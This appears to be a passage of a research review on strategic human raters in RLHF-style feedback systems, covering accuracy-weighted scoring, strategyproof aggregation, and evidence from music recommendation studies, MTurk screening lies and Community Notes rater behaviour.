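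Developers have often used their own judgment as the standard. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. A rater who wants to pass such a test should predict the researchers' answers.

Some questions may have no stable answer to check raters against. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up a preference on the spot, especially on questions of value. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who used the majority view as the right answer would therefore reward raters for matching a standard that depended on who else was in the pool.

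Researchers have proposed several substitutes for judging raters against a later outcome. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) mixes in questions with known answers and pays a bonus to raters who do well on them. These questions should have very certain answers and look like the others, so they can detect carelessness but not dishonesty about a disputed question. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether raters are consistent with themselves, because comparing them with an expert works poorly when tastes differ. This check would not catch a rater who always favours the same political side.

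Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, with formulas that make honesty an equilibrium. Most versions assume that a rater's payoff is linear in her score. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, remove this assumption by making high scores more likely under honesty than under any other strategy. Honesty is then best for any payoff that rises with the score. They give a mechanism that achieves this for questions with two possible answers. Such a guarantee would suit raters who need a minimum score to keep their jobs, but it does not cover repeated cycles in which a rater's earlier scores change her later influence.

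### How long raters stay

The weighting rule has a long memory. Suppose a new rater joins with less weight than an established one but is more accurate, with an expected squared error lower by at least Δ in every round. Hao and Duan prove that she overtakes him in expected raw weight within

ln(his weight / her weight) / (ηΔ)

rounds, rounded up. With 50 raters, a run of 100 rounds, a tenfold difference in weight and Δ = 0.1, the formula gives 124 rounds, which is longer than the whole run. The formula is an upper bound, but if the expected errors are 0.2 and 0.3, the exact figure is still 118. The step size gets smaller as the planned run gets longer, so the bound grows with √T. It fits within the run only if the run has at least about 153 rounds.

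These calculations depend on the weight that newcomers receive. In the same 100-round run, an expert with an average squared error of 0.2 has a raw weight of about 0.1 after 60 rounds. If a newcomer started with a weight of 1, she would have ten times as much influence as this veteran. Raters could then gain by leaving and returning under a new name. The developer could prevent this by giving newcomers a low starting weight, but good newcomers would then take a long time to gain influence.

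No theorem covers contracts, turnover and retraining schedules in online RLHF, but the earlier formulas suggest how they would matter. A six-month contract contains 6 monthly retraining cycles, 26 weekly ones or 182 daily ones. More frequent retraining calls for a smaller step size, but the step size shrinks only with the square root of the number of cycles, so the weights can move further in total during the same contract.

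Take again the rater with a belief of 0.5 who expects an average squared error of 0.1 per round after a 1 and 0.2 after a 0. If she wants a high raw weight at the end of her contract, her best reports with five raters and a two-year run are:

| Retraining | Cycles in the run | Step size | Cycles left in her contract | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 24 | 0.244 | 6 | 0.54 |
| Weekly | 104 | 0.117 | 26 | 0.58 |
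| Daily | 730 | 0.044 | 182 | 0.69 |

Adding more prompts to each cycle does not reduce this lie, because a single outcome still changes the rater's prospects for the rest of the contract. Delaying the updates would not help either.

Turnover shortens a rater's horizon. If she has a 4% chance of leaving after each weekly cycle, her effective horizon is 25 weeks, and she has less to gain from plans whose benefits come later. But a rater who knows she is about to leave has no stake in her next weight. With 26-week contracts and evenly spread starting dates, about 4% of reports would come from raters in their last week. They might still report honestly, but they would have no incentive from the weights to do so.

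A rater's incentives also depend on how she is paid. A flat fee per task gives her no reason to care about her weight, unless she can lose the job when it is low. A cut-off for keeping the job introduces the incentives of a contest. Hao and Duan give an example of a similar rule, in which a rater receives a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. If she believes 0.6, an honest report gives her an expected weight of 0.3, while reporting 0.8 gives her 0.6. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a platform's contracting process also selects which raters take part. A cut-off like this one would keep more of the people who exaggerate.

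### Raters who want a particular model

Hao and Duan's raters want weight for its own sake or for the pay. A rater might instead want the model to behave in a particular way. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with a developer who collects ratings only once. In their setup, raters have different tastes and there is no right answer. The developer wants the model that gives raters the highest average satisfaction. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting her tastes.

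One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers. For illustration, suppose the first rater cares only about detail and the second only about politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on politeness. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give A. Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as she likes detail. A's apparent value to her falls to 0, which lowers its total to 0.5. B's total is still 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give B. The first rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

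In the worst case, a single strategic rater can eliminate almost all of the group's satisfaction. Requiring a method to be strategyproof also limits the satisfaction it can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a classic theorem about voting to show that such a method must, in effect, either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. With k raters, it can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable satisfaction, or 20% for five raters, no matter how much data it has.

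They get around this by assuming that the developer can adjust each quality of the answers independently, and by accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality, then takes the median for each quality separately. In the example, suppose a third rater shares the second one's taste. The reported values for politeness are then 0, 1 and 1, so the median is 1, and it stays 1 if the first rater reports −1 instead of 0. The method also allows for errors in the estimates by choosing the model with the best worst-case result. Raters may still gain from lying because of these errors, but the limit on that gain halves when each rater judges four times as many pairs.

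The median protects against exaggeration here, although Hao and Duan rejected it because it doesn't learn which raters are accurate. Giving accurate raters more weight makes sense when raters disagree about facts that the developer can check later. The median suits disagreements about what raters want, because then no rater is more accurate than another.

Real raters may have both motives. In the earlier example of five equal raters, exaggeration would be deterred only over a horizon of about 1,000 rounds, or about 19 years of weekly retraining. The threat of a lower weight would therefore barely deter a rater who cares about the model and works on an ordinary contract.

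Asking raters for less information may help. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines raters who only choose the better answer and always make the same choice. They can lie about which answer they prefer but not about how strongly they prefer it. In this limiting case, standard RLHF is strategyproof and works like a set of separate votes on separate issues. The difference from this case shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive. But these choices also hide how confident raters are, and the accuracy-based weights depend on that information.

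Less is known about raters who try to steer a model over many cycles. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes strategic feedback as an unsolved design problem and notes that a deployed system changes the feedback it later receives. In a related setting, *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses users who steer an algorithm towards the items they prefer by engaging less with other items. In some cases, a more far-sighted algorithm is easier to steer because even a slight drop in engagement changes what it offers.

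## Evidence that people look ahead when they rate

A listener on a music service is like a rater who wants a particular model, because the songs she approves of today affect what she hears later. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, used this setting to test whether people consider the later effects of their feedback. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online, and analysed data from 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results.

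### Listeners who expect recommendations

Cen and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end of the study. They told the other half that the aim was to learn what the general population likes. Everyone then listened to music in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, each participant received one of three messages, chosen at random. The first said that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and the second that it would give more weight to listening time. The third asked participants to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. In fact, the player chose songs at random in both sessions.

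In the second session, those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, made 6.9 more clicks on other controls and spent nearly a fifth less time on each song. The messages also affected how many songs participants rated. Participants who thought the algorithm was tracking likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it was tracking listening time.

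Carelessness and fatigue cannot easily explain the effect of expecting recommendations, because random assignment should have spread careless and tired people evenly between the two halves. The songs also came from the same pool. The main difference was whether a participant's behaviour would affect her later, and someone who cared only about the current song would have had no reason to respond to that difference.

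Participants are also unlikely to have been trying to please the researchers, because each saw only one description of the study, and clicks on controls that nobody had mentioned also increased. But the promise of recommendations may have made the task more interesting, so that people pressed more buttons without planning anything. Expecting recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who often used music services and only 1.5 among the rest, which points towards planning because frequent users had more to gain from good recommendations. Cen and colleagues warn that such comparisons between subgroups are imprecise.

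The effect of the messages is weaker evidence that people look ahead. If people used the buttons differently to get better recommendations, the messages should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no clear sign of this. Habit or a wish to help the researchers may therefore explain part of the response.

The experiment did not test whether the likes were sincere, so the extra feedback may not have been false. But in a survey afterwards, some participants described misreporting for a later benefit. One hated a song by Blink-182 but gave it a like anyway to get more punk. Others said they withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that the service would not send them too many similar ones. About 47% of the answers described this kind of planning on the platforms people normally used, 28% did not and 25% were unclear. These figures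 are rough averages over ten attempts by ChatGPT to classify the answers, and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The survey question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it.

The experiment is evidence that people look beyond the next song when they rate, but it is not enough to estimate a discount factor because it tested only one delay. Suppose a third group had expected its recommendations a week later and had given 1.8 extra likes and dislikes instead of 3.6. If people respond in proportion to how much they value the recommendations, the discount factor would be about 0.5 per week.

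The listeners also had an easier problem than the experts in the theory. They had no rivals to predict and no accuracy score, and they could easily guess that liking a punk song would get them more punk songs.

### Lies to get into paid studies

Hao and Duan justify their model of strategic raters partly with evidence from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. They say that many workers there give false answers to screening questions in order to reach better-paid tasks, and they cite two papers. (They also mention weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain, supposedly to gain influence. A forecaster whose audience resents getting wet without warning would do the same.)

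*Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four studies in which a substantial number of workers falsely claimed characteristics, such as owning a certain product, to qualify. Workers did this both when a study stated its criteria and when they could infer the criteria from an earlier exclusion or from similar studies. When a study targets a rare group, even a small share of liars can make up most of the sample. If 2% of workers qualify and 5% of the others lie, 71% of those who get in are impostors.

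These lies require no long-term plan, since a worker who gets into a survey today is paid for that survey. Workers who figure out the criteria from an earlier exclusion are learning from the past, but this doesn't show that they care about distant rewards.

The second paper, *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020), examined the locations of respondents to 38 surveys meant for people in the United States. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents had a foreign internet address or used a service that masked their location. In one survey of 576 people, 24% of those using such a service failed at least one quality check, compared with 3% of respondents with ordinary American addresses.

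MTurk asks American workers for bank and tax details, and Kennedy and colleagues note that people can get around this by buying somebody else's account. A buyer presumably expects to use the account for many tasks, which hints at longer-term planning. But the aim of that planning is to get access to work. The bad answers that follow, such as nonsensical replies to open questions, look more like carelessness than an attempt to gain influence.

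Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, ran a cleaner test with 2,275 members of an American survey panel rather than crowd workers. They offered payment for a one-minute survey. Some people qualified only if they had recently had a flu vaccination, and others only if they had not. In a control group with no reason to lie, 52.2% reported a recent vaccination.

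| Payment | Reported a vaccination when it qualified them | Reported a vaccination when it disqualified them | Estimated share of ineligible people who lied, in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 63.1% | 46.5% | 22.8% and 10.9% |
| $10 | 62.8% | 41.8% | 22.2% and 19.9% |
| $20 | 62.1% | 46.7% | 20.7% and 10.5% |

Carelessness would not raise the number of vaccinations in one group and lower it in the other, so some people must have lied for the money. The reward was immediate, so the experiment shows that some people lie for a gain at the next step, but it does not test whether they are patient. Quadrupling the payment made no clear difference, so the experiment does not support the idea that people lie more when the pay is higher.

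Other evidence of false claims is harder to interpret. Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe an MTurk study for people who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp. Almost 900 workers began it, and all but 33 left when the researchers asked for a screenshot as proof. Many had probably lied, but some may have written the reviews and decided the pay wasn't worth the trouble.

### Reputation as a reason to care about later work

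MTurk workers have a long-term stake in how employers judge them, because employers can restrict tasks to workers with a high approval rate. *Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* (2020) quotes an email from one worker who had no other income and feared that a rejection would reduce the chances of getting better-paid surveys. This fear is a long-run motive, but the evidence is one person's account, which doesn't show how far ahead the worker was looking. It is also a motive to satisfy whoever approves the work, which in a survey with no right answers may only require looking careful.

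Workers with good reputations can be careless too. Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, tested 564 people and found significant inattention even among workers with MTurk's "Master" status, an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 approved tasks. Kay (2025) cites estimates, disputed by other researchers, that 74% to 97% of MTurk respondents are careless. Kay also cites an estimate that about 40% say they lie in surveys. Because carelessness may be this common, an inaccurate rating is poor evidence that the rater was planning ahead. To distinguish planning from carelessness, a researcher would have to change the later consequences of a rating and see whether the ratings change.

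### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), is a working system that scores raters over time. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and others rate the notes as helpful or not. An algorithm publishes notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. It then scores raters by whether their ratings matched its decisions, so it measures them against a kind of consensus rather than an independent outcome.

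An older version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives a rater's score as

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of her ratings that count towards the score, s is how many of them matched the final verdict, and h is how many notes she called helpful that other raters strongly identified as abusive. In the final round of scoring notes, the algorithm ignores raters with a score below 0.66. A rater with 20 ratings that count therefore needs at least 14 matches, and a single mistake about an abusive note would exclude her even if she had 20. Ratings count only if she makes them within 48 hours of a note's creation and before she could know the verdict. This rule stops people from building up a score by rating old notes with known verdicts, so the designers evidently expected some raters to plan ahead.

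In September 2022, Twitter added a score called Rating Impact. New contributors started at zero and had to reach five before they could write notes. A contributor who changes her ratings to earn that right is thinking beyond the next rating.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for such changes in the public data. They reconstructed the algorithm's estimates of where each rater stood on the main political divide and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 raters active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched their politics and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also shifted their activity away from controversial notes, by 7.5 percentage points relative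 to other raters. Unlike the experts in the theory, who must report on every event, these raters could protect their scores by skipping notes where they expected to be on the losing side.

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret the pattern as strategic conformity. It fits a long-run motive, since the reward is continued standing on the platform, but several other explanations fit too:

- According to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, the requirement to earn writing rights first applied only to new contributors and was extended to everyone later. The 1,202 established raters could therefore still write notes without earning the right when the comparison period began.
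- The Community Notes team said that the requirement had greatly improved the average note. People on both sides may sincerely agree more often about better notes.
- The platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, which may have changed who took part.
- The algorithm's estimates fitted the ratings less well after the change, with more than twice the squared error. A weaker correlation could partly reflect poorer estimates of people's politics.

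To explain conformity, Alimohammadi and colleagues model a rater as reporting a weighted average of her own view and the verdict she expects. If she would give a note 0.2, expects a verdict of 0.8 and puts 70% of the weight on her own view, she reports 0.38. The 30% weight on the expected verdict reflects both how much she would lose by disagreeing and how much she cares about the future. A patient rater with little to lose could therefore give the verdict the same weight as an impatient one with a lot to lose, so we could not infer a rater's discount factor from an estimate of this weight.

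One proposal is to give more influence to raters whose ratings are predictable given their politics, even if they disagree with the majority. This reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%. It would remove the reward for conformity, but a rater who wanted influence might then gain it by always rating along party lines, which is also predictable.

A clearer sign of looking ahead would be a rater who builds up a good record and then uses it to mislead. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) describes this strategy, in which someone rates many notes honestly and a few targeted notes dishonestly. It presents the strategy as a possibility and does not directly measure how people respond to reputations. The attacks it identifies as most common are partisan bloc voting, random rating and giving every note the same rating, none of which requires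 much foresight.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the real algorithm on 10,750 simulated raters. When about 12% of the raters were dishonest and consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. The dishonest raters had shifted the consensus so far that the filter for bad raters no longer caught them. Because Truong and colleagues programmed this behaviour, the result isn't evidence of what real raters want or how far ahead they look.

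### What is known about horizons

None of these studies estimates a discount factor or measures how raters in RLHF value later influence. The winner of the 2017 Kaggle contest optimised forecasts for a later prize, but one contestant is weak evidence of how common such planning is among paid raters.

How long people stay is easier to observe. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of Community Notes authors in early 2023 were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44% in late 2024. If authors leave at a constant rate, these figures imply that 98.2% and 96.9% stay from one week to the next. A perfectly patient author would then have an effective horizon of about 57 weeks in early 2023 and 32 weeks in late 2024, and any impatience would shorten it.

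These figures describe people who write notes, and raters may stay longer or leave sooner. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) also covers only writing, and it infers contributors' motives from their behaviour without asking them. Contracts also limit the horizons of paid raters, unless they expect a renewal, but we would still need to measure how much they care about their influence during the contract.
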